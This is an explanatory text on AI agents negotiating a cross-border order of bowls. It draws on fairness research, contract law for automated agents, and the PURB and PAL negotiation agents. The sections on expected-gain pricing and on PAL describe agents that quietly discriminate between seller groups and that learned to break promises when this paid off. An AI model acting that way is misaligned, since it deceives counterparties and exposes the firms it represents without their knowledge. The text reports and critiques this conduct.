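| Contribution | The side that agreed to wait gets what waiting added | €10.00 | €3,000 | €1,000 |
| Need | The smaller firm gets three-quarters | €12.00 | €1,000 | €3,000 |
| Going price | Similar bowls sell for €10.60 | €10.60 | €2,400 | €1,600 |

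The contribution rule can justify more than one split. The 4-week deal would give each firm 1,000 euros, and waiting adds 2,000 euros to share. The retailer could claim the extra money because it agreed to wait, but the pottery could also claim it because the savings arise in its workshop. The pottery's claim would put the price at 12 euros instead of 10.

Neither firm can work out equal shares, because neither knows the other's limit. In practice, people often meet halfway between two offers. If the retailer's agent has offered 9.50 euros and the pottery has asked for 12.50, halfway is 11. If the pottery had asked for 14.50, halfway would have been 12, and the pottery would have gained another 1,000 euros just by opening higher.

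### High first prices

How high a person opens is a bargaining habit, so the agent can infer little from it about what split they think is fair. Suppose the pottery's owner asks 18 euros for 8-week delivery. If the owner is used to haggling, they may think 11 euros is fair and expect to get there after a few rounds. A buyer used to fixed prices might take 18 euros as an insult, or as the real price, and leave.

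The agent could make the opposite mistake by opening at 11 euros and refusing to move on the grounds that that price is already fair. An owner who expects both sides to make concessions would see this as stubbornness, so the agent would do better to open at 10 euros and raise its offer. But a low opening offer could offend an owner whose first price is final.

Even buyers in the same market differ over haggling. *When Do Fair Beliefs Influence Bargaining Behavior* mentions car shoppers who preferred the no-haggle policy of Saturn, an American car brand. The retailer's agent can check past orders from the pottery to see whether it tends to haggle. If the final price was usually a third below the first, an opening price of 18 euros is an invitation to haggle.

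### What people offer and refuse

Most of the evidence on how ideas of fairness vary comes from the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and a responder either accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. Students typically offer 40 to 45% of the sum on average and refuse offers of 20% about half the time. If players cared only about money, responders would accept any positive offer, so proposers would offer almost nothing.

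In 1991, Alvin Roth and three colleagues ran the ultimatum game with students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Tokyo and Jerusalem. Each student played ten rounds, each with a new partner. Offers were highest in the United States and Yugoslavia, lower in Japan and lowest in Israel. The four groups behaved alike in a market game, where several buyers competed for one seller's good, so differences in translation or currency probably don't explain the ultimatum results. The groups that made lower offers didn't reject offers more often. Roth and his colleagues concluded that the groups differed in what they considered a reasonable offer, not in how tough they were.

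In *Ultimatum bargaining behavior in Israel, Japan, Slovenia, and the United States*, Costa-Gomes and Zauner later fitted the same data with a model in which players also care about each other's earnings. They found that in all four countries, responders on average disliked the proposer earning money. People may therefore refuse an offer partly to stop the other side from profiting.

Students in big cities lead fairly similar lives, so a team of anthropologists and economists took the game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers. The team first reported its results in *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001). The fuller account by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, covers 564 pairs. Each pair played once, anonymously, for at least a day's wages. These are some of the groups:

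| Group | Average offer | Offers refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |

The Hadza mostly refused low offers, as students do. The Machiguenga accepted nearly everything, although more than three-quarters of their offers were below 30%. Students almost never refuse offers of more than half, but the Au and Gnau refused them about as often as offers of less than half. Henrich and colleagues suggest that this reflects daily life in these villages, where accepting even an unrequested gift creates a debt. The giver can call in the debt at an awkward time, and until then the receiver has lower status, so people often turn down very large gifts.

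A pottery owner with similar expectations might distrust a surprisingly high offer. An owner who expected 11 euros and was offered 12.50 could wonder what the retailer would want in return. The agent would have to explain why the price is high and make clear that it comes with no other conditions.

Other groups also seem to have treated the game like a familiar situation. In Lamalera, Indonesia, whale hunters divide each catch into fixed parts for the harpooner, the crew, the sailmaker and others, and the average offer was 57%. The researcher there used cigarettes instead of money so that the game wouldn't look like gambling. Successful Aché hunters give up their own share of the meat, and 95% of Aché proposers offered 40% or more.

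Two features of a society accounted for 47% of the variation in average offers between groups: how much people's livelihoods depended on cooperating with non-relatives, and how large and market-oriented the society was. But an agent deals with a person, and group membership accounted for only about 12% of the variation in individual offers. Age, sex, education and relative wealth didn't consistently predict offers. What counts as a group is also unclear. Hadza in the largest camp offered 40% on average and those in smaller camps 27%, although people move freely between camps.

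One comparison is especially close to bargaining across cultures. In an Ecuadorian community where Achuar and Quichua people live together and intermarry, the researcher paired players from the two groups at random. Achuar proposers offered 43% and Quichua proposers 25%. Both faced the same mix of responders, so the higher Achuar offers can't be explained by responders who were harder to please. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 14 Achuar and 15 Quichua proposers.

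### Why country averages don't settle it

*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. The average offer was 40% of the sum, and responders refused 16% of offers. Offers did not differ significantly between regions, but responders in Asia refused more often than those in the United States, after allowing for the size of the offer. "Asia" here meant Indonesia, Japan, Mongolia and Papua New Guinea, so this result is no basis for predicting what a particular person in Japan will refuse. Responders in the western United States also refused less often than those in the east.

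Hofstede's country scores for individualism and for acceptance of unequal power predicted neither offers nor refusals. Of the cultural measures the researchers tried, only respect for authority had a clear link to either. Offers were lower in countries where people respect authority more.

Oosterbeek and colleagues also point out a weakness in the usual experiments, which compare one city per country. Roth's team found higher offers in the United States than in Japan, but a 1999 study by Buchan, Croson and Johnson found the reverse. Experiments of this kind can't rule out that Pittsburgh differs from another American city as much as it differs from Tokyo.

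### What the game leaves out

In the ultimatum game, both players know the sum they are dividing. The pottery's owner doesn't know that the firms have 4,000 euros to share, so the owner can't tell that 10 euros a bowl would give the pottery only a quarter of it. The owner can compare that price with the pottery's costs and with what other buyers pay. An owner who would refuse a quarter of a known sum might happily sell at 10 euros. Another might accept a quarter in the game but refuse 11 euros a bowl because a neighbour got 11.50.

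The players also receive the money from an experimenter, whereas the pottery has to make the bowls. This difference can change what people think they deserve. When students earned the role of proposer by winning a quiz, they offered less and responders accepted less. Describing the proposer as a seller who sets a price shifted average offers by about 10% of the sum, which would be about 400 euros for the bowls.

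A single anonymous game also removes most of the practical reasons to be generous or tough. A pottery that refuses a poor price this season may get a better one next season, and a retailer that pays well may get its bowls first when the kilns are full. Henrich has written that the games measure behaviour in brief dealings for cash, not generosity to family or loyalty to friends. The Machiguenga's low offers to strangers therefore don't show that they are selfish, nor does their acceptance of a low offer show that they think it is fair.

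### An agent that maximises its expected gain

People in most of the 15 societies offered more than they needed to. The Tsimane, for example, offered 37% on average, though nearly half of their 70 offers were 30% or less and nobody refused any of them. Software that had learned these acceptance rates and aimed only for its principal's gain would offer much less.

Suppose an agent has estimated how often sellers in two groups accept different shares of the surplus. The figures are invented. The expected gain is the share the agent keeps multiplied by the chance of acceptance:

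| Share offered to the seller | Chance that group A accepts | Buyer's expected gain from A | Chance that group B accepts | Buyer's expected gain from B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | – | – | 0.90 | 72% |
| 30% | 0.50 | 35% | 0.95 | 66.5% |
| 40% | 0.90 | 54% | 1.00 | 60% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 50% | – | – |

The agent does best by offering 40% to group A and 20% to group B. If it knew each pottery's limit, it would offer a pottery in group A 10.60 euros a bowl and an identical pottery in group B 9.80 euros. The first would gain 1,600 euros and the second 800.

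Nobody told the agent to treat the groups differently, and the usual statistics wouldn't show that it does. It reaches a deal in 90% of its negotiations with each group, and each deal produces the same joint gain of 4,000 euros. The retailer would notice only if it compared the prices it pays similar sellers.

Whether or not an agent should be allowed to set prices by group, the low offer can leave the buyer worse off if the agent doesn't know which group the seller belongs to. Suppose sellers in group A would accept an offer of 20% only one time in five. If the agent thinks the seller is equally likely to belong to either group, an offer of 20% is worth 44% of the surplus to the buyer on average, and an offer of 40% is worth 57%. Offering less than 40% is better for the buyer only when the agent is at least about 75% sure that the seller is in group B, and knowing the seller's country seldom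 justifies that much confidence.

The calculation also covers only one order. The retailer's expected gain would be 2,880 euros if a group B seller who got 20% never sold to it again, but 4,800 euros if a seller who got 40% filled a second order on the same terms.

Finally, a small retailer has few records from which to estimate acceptance rates. Simulated sellers are a poor substitute because language models playing the ultimatum game have refused offers more often in Punjabi and Gujarati than in English.

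### People and machines in the same trading game

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that included a program that makes offers in much this way. In the experiment, 216 people in the United States traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player began with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar. Players took turns proposing trades, such as four red chips for three green ones, which the other two could accept or decline. Each player made three proposals. Each person played two games and received their gains from one of them, chosen at random, as a bonus.

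The researchers then replayed the same games with groups of language-model agents and with groups of Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent starts with probabilities for the other players' values, rules out values that don't fit what they accept or decline, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. With three colours, the results were:

| Players | Share of the best possible joint gain | Proposer's average gain per accepted trade | Chips given per chip received in accepted trades |
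| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

The small difference in joint gain between people and GPT-4o was not statistically significant, but they traded differently. People tended to trade equal numbers of chips. GPT-4o offered many chips for few, and the other GPT-4o agents usually accepted. It often used up chips early and couldn't take a better trade later. The models were instructed to make as much money as possible and never to propose a trade at a loss, but they sometimes proposed such trades.

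People's habit of trading chips one for one resembles meeting halfway on price. Suppose two players both value green chips at 50 cents, but one values blue chips at 20 cents and the other at 90 cents. If the first gives the second five blue chips for five green ones, the first gains $1.50 and the second gains $2. People who can't observe each other's gains may instead judge fairness by the number of chips exchanged, which they can check. An agent that ignores this could make an offer that is generous in money but still looks unfair.

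The Bayesian agents might score lower against people. They assumed that others would accept any trade that left them better off, however lopsided, and they played only against copies of themselves, which did accept such trades. People might refuse them out of resentment, as responders do in the ultimatum game. Qian and colleagues never mixed the types of player, so the experiment can't show who would have gained if a person had faced a Bayesian agent or GPT-4o. They suggest that people might bargain harder if they realised they were facing a model that concedes too readily. The language models date from 2024, the players couldn't talk to each other, and all the people were in the United States, so the experiment also can't show how the comparison would turn out under other conditions.

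A retailer judging its own agent should look at how the agent reached its deals as well as what they were worth. For a while, an agent that gives away too much and one that presses every seller for concessions could produce deals with the same total value.

### Giving a reason for the price

The retailer's agent only has to find a reason for one price that both sides can accept. It doesn't have to persuade the pottery's owner that equal shares are fairer than shares by need. The agent can look for clues in the owner's arguments. An owner who mentions what other shops pay is thinking of the going price, while one who mentions wages or a bad winter is thinking of need.

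"An even split of our gains" is a poor reason to give, because the owner can't check it and the agent would have to reveal the retailer's limit to prove it. A public price is easier to accept. Suppose the pottery's catalogue lists the bowls at 11.50 euros each for orders of 500. The agent could write:

> Your catalogue lists these bowls at €11.50 each for orders of 500. We would like 1,000, and we can wait eight weeks so that you can fire them when your kilns are free. Would €11.20 a bowl suit you?

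At that price the retailer gains 1,800 euros and the pottery 2,200, which is within the 300 euros that the mandate allows for goodwill. The agent justifies the offer by citing the going price and a contribution the owner can see, a larger order and a convenient date. If the owner answers that a small workshop can't afford the discount, the agent can go up to 11.30 euros. It could also ask the retailer about paying on the day of delivery, since the pottery may need cash sooner more than a higher price.

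The agent should work out its price from the reason it gives. If it chose 9.80 euros because sellers like this one usually give in at that price, and then searched the market for a quotation to justify it, the quotation might be accurate, but the explanation would be false, which the mandate forbids.

Giving a reason also commits a negotiator to applying it when it favors the other side. *When Do Fair Beliefs Influence Bargaining Behavior* treats a change in market conditions as one thing that can alter what people consider fair. If the owner shows that clay has become more expensive since the catalogue came out, the agent should accept a correspondingly higher price, or consult the retailer if that price would exceed the agent's limits. If the agent relies on the catalogue only when it lowers the price, the owner has little reason to believe the agent's next explanation.

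## Settling when an agreement is binding

Once a price and date suit both sides, the agent has to know whether they have a deal. The pottery's owner might write "yes" to accept the terms, to acknowledge the message, or to be polite to a customer. Dictionaries translate the Japanese word "hai" as "yes", for example, but a listener may say it only to show that they are following.

The management writer Erin Meyer, in *Getting to Sí, Ja, Oui, Hai, and Da*, advises negotiators to avoid yes-or-no questions where people dislike saying no. A negotiator can ask how long a job would take instead of whether the other side will do it.

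### What people think they have agreed to

Some negotiators settle one issue at a time, while others regard nothing as settled until they have seen the whole deal. Suppose the pottery's owner agrees to 11 euros a bowl while discussing 8-week delivery, and a few messages later agrees to deliver in 4 weeks. An agent that treats each issue as settled separately would combine the two answers into a 4-week deal at 11 euros. The pottery never offered that deal and would lose 1 euro a bowl on it. The agent should therefore record each yes with all the terms under discussion at the time.

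People also differ over what a signed contract means. Some treat its terms as final, while others see it as the start of a relationship in which partners adjust the terms when circumstances change. If the price of gas for the kilns doubled after signing, an owner who held the second view might ask for another 50 cents a bowl and expect a friendly discussion. The retailer might take the request as an attempt to break the contract.

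Jeswald Salacuse, a law professor at Tufts University, asked business executives, lawyers and graduate students to rate their own negotiating style on ten scales, one of which ran from seeking a contract to seeking a relationship. His 1998 report covered 310 people. In a later article in Ivey Business Journal, *The Top Ten Ways That Culture Can Affect International Negotiations*, he put the total at over 400, from twelve nationalities. Among the Spanish respondents, 74% sought a contract, compared with 33% of the Indian respondents.

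Most people in every national group preferred detailed agreements to general ones. Only 11% of the British favoured general agreements, compared with 45.5% of both the Japanese and the Germans. Salacuse thought the number of lawyers in the sample might partly explain the overall preference for detail.

The national groups were too small to guide an agent. The 45.5% figure fits 5 people out of 11, and the Spanish and Indian figures fit 14 out of 19 and 3 out of 9. At those sizes, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 51% to 88% for Spain and from 12% to 65% for India, so they would overlap even for the two groups furthest apart. The survey also relied on self-reports and had no question about when people considered a yes binding.

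### "That should be possible"

Suppose the retailer's agent writes on 7 December, "Could you deliver 1,000 bowls in 4 weeks at €13 each?" The owner replies, "That should be possible." The agent records this as an accepted order, and the retailer promises 600 of the bowls to a restaurant chain for early January.

The owner meant that the pottery would try. It hasn't arranged any overtime, because it starts work only when both sides have signed an order. In the third week the agent asks for shipping details and learns that the kilns are full. To keep its promise to the restaurants, the retailer buys 600 bowls from a wholesaler at 17 euros each, 4 euros more than it expected to pay. The extra 2,400 euros is more than the 2,000-euro surplus that the two firms could have shared from 4-week delivery.

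The agent's first mistake was asking "Could you deliver", which is a question about ability, and the owner answered it as one. The agent then recorded its own interpretation instead of the owner's words, so nobody at the retailer had a reason to doubt the order before reselling the bowls.

### How the sales convention treats the reply

If the firms ended up in court, the United Nations sales convention of 1980 might determine whether they had a contract. It applies by default to sales between businesses in different member countries, though the parties can exclude it. According to UNCITRAL (2026), the UN's commission on international trade law, the members on 1 September 2026 included Germany, China, Japan and South Korea, but not India, Indonesia or Ireland.

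The convention generally doesn't require a written or signed contract, so the retailer is right that chat messages can be enough. If the retailer knew what the owner meant by "that should be possible", or could not have been unaware of it, that meaning applies. Otherwise, the words mean what a reasonable person in the retailer's position would have understood. A court would also consider the negotiations, the firms' earlier dealings and what they did afterwards.

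On a first order, the retailer might argue that a reasonable buyer would take the reply as acceptance. That argument would be much weaker on a fifth order if the pottery had begun work on the previous four only after receiving a signed form. The agent's own notes could weaken it further if they recorded that this owner writes "that should be possible" to mean "we will try", because the retailer could hardly claim it had no way of knowing.

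Trade customs bind parties that have agreed to them. A custom can also bind a firm that ought to have known of it, but only if it is widely known and regularly followed in that kind of international trade. If potteries in one valley customarily treat no deal as final until there is a stamped order, that custom probably wouldn't bind a foreign retailer that had never heard of it.

Silence alone is not acceptance. If the agent writes "we will assume you agree unless we hear from you by Friday", it can't count on having a contract on Saturday unless the firms have an established practice of dealing that way. A reply that changes the price, quantity or delivery date is normally a counteroffer, so "yes, in 8 weeks" does not accept an offer to deliver in 4 weeks.

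### Rules for what an agent does

The sales convention predates AI agents. In 2024 UNCITRAL adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that has no force until a country enacts it. The accompanying guide describes automated systems as tools with no will of their own (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under the Model Law, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed what the system did.

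Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing a system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out, even if the outcome was unexpected. So if the retailer's agent accepts 13.50 euros for 8-week delivery, above its limit of 13, the retailer can't get out of the agreement by blaming the software.

Article 8, which countries can leave out, gives the retailer limited relief. The pottery could not rely on an acceptance if the retailer could not reasonably have expected it and the pottery knew, or should have known, that the retailer didn't expect it. An acceptance at 130 euros a bowl would probably meet both conditions, but one at 13.50 euros probably wouldn't, because the pottery can't know the secret limit in the agent's mandate.

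A Singapore case shows why the second condition matters. In 2017, a fault on a cryptocurrency platform led to automated trades at about 250 times the market price, and the platform reversed them. Singapore's highest court held in 2020 that the platform had no right to reverse the trades, largely because the programmer who wrote the winning party's software had not known that they would result from a mistake. Under article 8, the platform could also have argued that the other side should have known.

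Neither article resolves the dispute over "that should be possible", because the software misinterpreted a person in that case. The drafters considered a rule for deciding what a party knows or intends when a system acts for it, but left the question to judges.

It is unclear whether any country has enacted the model law. UNCITRAL's September table has no column for it, and a separate summary by UNCITRAL (2026) lists only three other model laws as enacted in 2025. In a May 2026 note, the secretariat outlined a plan to merge six electronic-commerce texts, including the model law, and described the uptake of such texts as uneven (UNCITRAL, 2026).

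Some countries are legislating on parts of this subject. In May 2026 the Parliament of Mauritius passed *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026*, which recognises contracts made between a person and an automated system or between two such systems. The act also lets a person withdraw a typing error, such as 1.12 euros instead of 11.20, if the other side's system gave no chance to correct it, and if the person reports it promptly and has not benefited from it. The act has no rule on attribution or unexpected actions, and it takes effect only on a date the government sets.

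Firms can write their own rules in the meantime. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a May draft for the European Law Institute, contains clauses based on the model law. It is not yet an official position of the institute. At its July session, the UN commission told its secretariat to cooperate on the project, according to *Notes from UNCITRAL* (ICLRC, 2026), an account by observers from a Russian research centre.

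Under one clause, a firm is bound by its agent's unexpected action unless it promptly notifies the other side. The firms have to choose what "unexpected" means. One option covers any action that departs from the settings the user gave the agent in line with the contract. If those settings included a secret price limit, the retailer might use this option to cancel an order at 13.50 euros, and the pottery would have had no warning. The pottery would be safer with a definition based on what both firms could reasonably expect. The drafters also note that the cost of a framework agreement is a reason not to write one for a single sale. The retailer might want one if it orders every season, but for a single order of bowls it needs something simpler.

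### Getting a clear yes

The agent can start by labelling its proposals:

| Label | What the sender is committed to | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploratory | Nothing | "Would a later date lower the price?" |
| Conditional | The terms, if a named event happens first | "We will pay €11 a bowl if our buyer approves a sample." |
| Binding | The terms, if the other side confirms in time | "We offer €11 a bowl for delivery by 1 February. If you confirm by Friday, we have a contract." |

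The agent should apply the same labels to the owner's replies. It should treat "That should be possible" as exploratory until the owner says otherwise, and the retailer shouldn't promise the bowls to anyone based on that reply.

Next, the agent restates all the terms in both languages. It should give a calendar date and a place, because "four weeks" could run from the message, the signed order or the first payment, and could end when the bowls leave the workshop or when they arrive. Someone fluent in both languages, or a separate translation program, can translate the owner's version back to check it against the other version. The check should cover verbs as well as numbers, since "will deliver" can easily become "should be able to deliver". If the versions differ, the firms should correct them before either side confirms.

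The confirmation has to come from someone with authority to bind the firm. The person answering the pottery's messages might be the owner's nephew, who can discuss dates but can't commit kiln time. National law usually determines who can bind a firm, so the agent should ask who signs the pottery's orders, and the retailer should name its own signatory. If the pottery also uses an agent, that agent's message counts as confirmation only if both firms have agreed that it does.

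After "that should be possible", the agent could write:

> Thank you. I am an automated assistant and can misread a polite answer, so I would like to check the terms before anyone relies on them. We are discussing 1,000 bowls at €13 each, €13,000 in total, arriving at our warehouse by 4 January 2027. This becomes an order only when you and our buyer have both written "I confirm this order". Which day would you start firing? If a later date would be easier, please tell us the date and the price.

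The question about firing is harder to answer out of courtesy than "is that agreed?", because the owner has to check the kiln schedule. The owner might reply that 4 January would mean overtime, but 1 February would be easy at 11 euros. The retailer would then gain 2,000 euros instead of 1,000 and would know not to promise any bowls for January.

The firms should also agree how either side can reopen the terms. They might let the pottery move the delivery date by up to five days with two weeks' notice, and require a discussion of the price if gas costs rise by more than a fifth. If the discussion fails, the original terms stand. An owner who sees the contract as the start of a relationship then has a legitimate way to ask for changes, and the retailer knows which changes to plan for.

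Without such a rule, the agent could change a contract by accident. Under the sales convention, the parties can modify a contract by agreement alone. If the owner wrote in January, "We may need another week", and the agent politely answered "no problem", the retailer might have accepted a later date. A written contract can require changes to be signed, but a firm may lose the right to enforce that requirement if it leads the other side to rely on an informal change. The agent should therefore answer such a message by saying that it will ask the buyer.

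### Formality and distrust

An owner who does business on trust may find all this insulting. Meyer warns that in some countries, pressing for a written contract can suggest that the negotiator doubts the other side's word. Experiments published in 2002 by Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan give this worry some support. People who had cooperated under a binding contract tended to credit the contract for the other person's good behaviour, and trust fell when the contract was no longer available. But a survey of companies buying computer services, published the same year by Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger, found that more detailed contracts went together with closer cooperation. Firms that already work well together may write better contracts, so the survey can't show that the contracts helped.

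The agent can reduce the risk of offence by explaining that it is checking because it might have misunderstood, as the message above does. The owner then has no reason to feel accused. The explanation is also true, as the mandate requires. The agent would be lying if it made up a limitation to gain an advantage, for example by claiming that its software could not accept a price above 11 euros.

Nobody seems to have tested this wording, and the studies of contracts and trust concern people dealing with people. An owner might excuse pedantry in a machine, or might ask why the retailer sent one that can't understand a simple answer. Someone at the retailer could phone first to introduce the agent and explain that it repeats terms. The agent should then use the full procedure once per order, for the price, quantity and date, and let the owner write everything else in the usual way.

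## Predicting whether the counterpart will keep its word

Suppose the pottery's owner has written "I confirm this order" for 1,000 bowls at 11 euros each, to arrive by 1 February. The retailer will gain 2,000 euros if the bowls arrive on time. But a better-paying customer may turn up in January, or a kiln may break. Suing a small foreign firm over an 11,000-euro order would seldom be worth the cost, so the retailer's agent needs to estimate how much of its promise the pottery will keep.

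The most relevant evidence comes from studies published in 2011 and 2012, in which two negotiating programs played against students in Lebanon, the United States and Israel. Neither program used a language model. Both played a game in which either side could agree to a trade and then not deliver.

### Colored Trails

In Colored Trails, two players cross a board of 35 coloured squares. Each starts with 24 chips, eight steps from a goal square, and entering a square costs one chip of that square's colour. In each round, one player proposes a trade of chips and the other accepts or declines. Both then decide simultaneously how many chips to send. They can send all, some or none of what they promised, or more than they promised. Each may then move one square. The game ends when someone reaches the goal or goes three rounds without moving.

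A player earns 100 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each leftover chip, and loses 10 for each square they fall short. On some boards each player needs chips that the other has, and on others only one player needs help. Both can see the whole board and all the chips, so, unlike the retailer and the pottery, each knows exactly what the other needs.

Suppose each player lacks the three chips for the last three squares of their path, and they agree to swap three chips for three. If no other trades follow, the scores are:

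| | First player's score | Second player's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both deliver | 180 | 180 |
| Only the second delivers | 195 | 50 |
| Only the first delivers | 50 | 195 |
| Neither delivers | 65 | 65 |

Keeping the three chips earns a player 15 points more than sending them, whatever the other player does. If both keep their chips, each ends up with 65 points instead of 180. Sarit Kraus (2016) reports in *Human-Agent Decision-making* that in the standard game-theoretic solution players should not keep their agreements. When her group had agents follow this solution in games with people, the agents usually failed to reach the goal. A real game has several rounds, and a person who receives nothing in one round has little reason to send anything in the next.

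### A formula for reliability

Both studies measured how far a player kept an agreement by comparing two scores of the player on the receiving end:

reliability = score with the chips that arrived ÷ score with the chips promised

Both scores leave out whatever the receiving player sends in return. In the example, a player who receives all three promised chips can finish with 195 points. If only two arrive, the player stops one square short with 85 points, so the sender's reliability is 85 ÷ 195, or 0.44. Counting chips would give 0.67, which would not reflect that the missing chip kept the player from reaching the goal.

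The formula is also lenient because the receiving player still has 65 points if no chips arrive, which gives the sender a reliability of 0.33 instead of 0. Subtracting those 65 points from both scores would measure only the benefit of the promise, giving a reliability of 0.15 for two chips and 0 for none.

The bowl order is a simpler case because the retailer gains nothing without a deal. If 900 bowls arrive on time and the retailer pays only for those, it gains 1,800 of the promised 2,000 euros, so the pottery's reliability is 0.9. If all 1,000 arrive four weeks late and the delay costs the retailer 1 euro a bowl, it gains 1,000 euros and the reliability is 0.5. The agent should apply the formula only to confirmed orders, since an owner who wrote "that should be possible" may not have promised anything.

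### PURB, an agent with no prior data

Gal, Kraus and colleagues designed the first of the two agents, Personality Utility Rule Based (PURB), for countries where nobody knows how people will respond to it. They described it in *An Adaptive Agent for Negotiating with People in Different Cultures* (2011).

PURB tracked how often a person offered more chips than they asked for and what share of their promised chips they sent. It always kept its first agreement in full. After that, it sent everything it had promised to people whose reliability was in the top third of the scale and nothing to those in the bottom third. For people in the middle, its decision depended on which players needed the other's help to reach the goal. If a swap would let both players reach it, for example, PURB sent half its chips two times out of three and all of them otherwise. PURB also gave more weight to a person's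 score the more cooperative that person had been when it chose which trades to propose or accept.

The researchers tested PURB on 209 students in Lebanon and the United States, each of whom played one game.

| | PURB's score | People's score | PURB's reliability | People's reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lebanon | 159 | 180 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| United States | 170 | 146 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

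PURB came to behave very differently in Lebanon and the United States, although it had no information about which country it was playing in. In one game in each country, a student proposed the same trade of three green chips for two grey ones, and PURB accepted. It then sent all its promised chips to the Lebanese student and none to the American.

PURB lost in Lebanon partly because its three categories of reliability were too coarse. When students there depended on PURB to reach the goal, their reliability was 0.87 and PURB's was 0.99. When each side needed the other, the students' reliability was 0.96. Both of the students' figures fall in the top third of the scale, so PURB treated them as fully trustworthy in both cases.

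Broken promises can't explain the whole gap. When each side needed the other, PURB and the Lebanese students were equally reliable, at 0.96, but the students scored 180 and PURB 160 because the students got better terms. If kept, the agreed trades would have given the students 127 points on average and PURB 118, since PURB's formula gave more weight to the scores of people who kept their word. In the United States, where PURB rated people as less reliable, such trades would have given PURB 151 points and the students there 136.

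A counterpart's record of keeping promises makes its offers worth more, but it isn't a reason to accept a smaller share. If a pottery has delivered every order on time, the retailer can stop paying for a backup supplier, but the retailer's agent doesn't have to agree to 12 euros a bowl instead of 11.

Generous offers can also mislead an agent. The students made the first proposal in every game, before they had seen how PURB behaved. On average, those proposals would have given PURB 138 points in the United States and 99 in Lebanon. Gal and colleagues suggest that the Americans may have offered more because they weren't prepared to send everything they offered. As a rough check, multiplying each figure by the average reliability in that country gives about 90 points in both.

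The retailer's agent can discount offers in the same way. If a pottery asks 10.50 euros for 8-week delivery, the retailer stands to gain 2,500 euros, but if the pottery's reliability is 0.6, the offer is worth about 1,500. An offer of 11 euros from a pottery with a reliability of 0.95 is worth 1,900 euros.

These results are weak evidence about how Lebanese or American firms behave. The players were all students, averaging 20 years old in Lebanon and 23 in the United States. They received a flat $15 or $20 however they played, so breaking a promise neither earned nor cost them money. The researchers told them they were playing another person. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports that people cooperate significantly less with AI agents than with humans when they know which they are facing, and that willingness to exploit a machine differs between countries.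 A pottery owner who knows that the retailer has sent an agent might therefore keep fewer promises than the students did, or might behave no differently.

### PAL, an agent trained on each country

The second agent, PAL (Personality Adaptive Learning), began with a model of how people in each country had played. In *A Cultural Sensitive Agent for Human-Computer Negotiation*, Haim, Gal and colleagues (2012) trained it on 222 games that people had played against PURB and 112 games between people in the United States and Israel. They also ran 64 games in Lebanon with a version of PURB that broke far more promises, so that PAL could learn how people there reacted to an unreliable partner.

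Neural networks were trained on these games to estimate how likely a person was to accept an offer and how many chips they would then send. The inputs could include both players' scores, how generous the offer was and how well each side had kept earlier agreements.

PAL combined the estimates in an influence diagram, a chart that links an agent's decisions to uncertain events and payoffs. Before making an offer, PAL accounted for whether the person would accept, how many chips each side might send, and what it could propose in the following round. It looked only two rounds ahead because its predictions became less accurate later in the game. Beyond that, it used a rough estimate of its final score. It then worked backwards to find the choices with the highest expected score. When several proposals came within 10 points of the best one, it picked among them at random.

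This example, with invented figures, shows how PAL uses this method to decide whether to keep a promise. PAL has agreed to send three chips that are worth 15 points to it, and it will need one more trade with the same person to reach the goal. The person is 80% likely to deliver in that trade if PAL sends the chips now, and 20% likely if it doesn't. If delivery is worth 100 points, sending the chips adds 60 points to PAL's expected score from the next trade. That is more than the 15 points it gives up, so PAL keeps its promise. If PAL needed nothing more from the person after this round, it would only lose 15 points by sending the chips, so it would withhold them.

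Haim and colleagues tested PAL on 157 students, again with one game each. The students believed they were facing another person.

| | PAL's score | People's score | PAL's reliability | People's reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lebanon | 132.6 | 94.86 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| United States | 192.6 | 75.77 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Israel | 152.75 | 97.85 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

PAL outscored people in all three countries while keeping its promises less than they did. Nobody had programmed it to withhold chips, but the researchers noticed that it consistently became much less reliable once it could reach the goal without help, and was less likely to keep an agreement that would let the person reach the goal. On the American boards where each side needed the other, PAL's reliability in such agreements was 0.05, while people's was 0.45 in agreements that would let PAL reach the goal.

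PAL also tended to be unreliable at first where people in earlier games had consistently been very unreliable or very reliable. In one Lebanese game, it kept a first agreement to swap two chips for two. The next agreement would give it the last chips it needed. PAL had learned that people in Lebanon were highly reliable, so it predicted that the student would deliver even if PAL did not, and it sent nothing. The student sent the promised chips, and PAL reached the goal. The retailer's agent could not do this under its mandate, because a promise it intends to break is a false statement.

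PAL was more reliable in longer games. In a game with one Israeli student, PAL kept the first two agreements in full, but the student sent nothing. PAL then sent nothing for the third and fourth agreements but kept the fifth, a one-for-one chip swap. In the sixth, the student kept a promise that gave PAL the chips it needed, and PAL withheld the three it owed.

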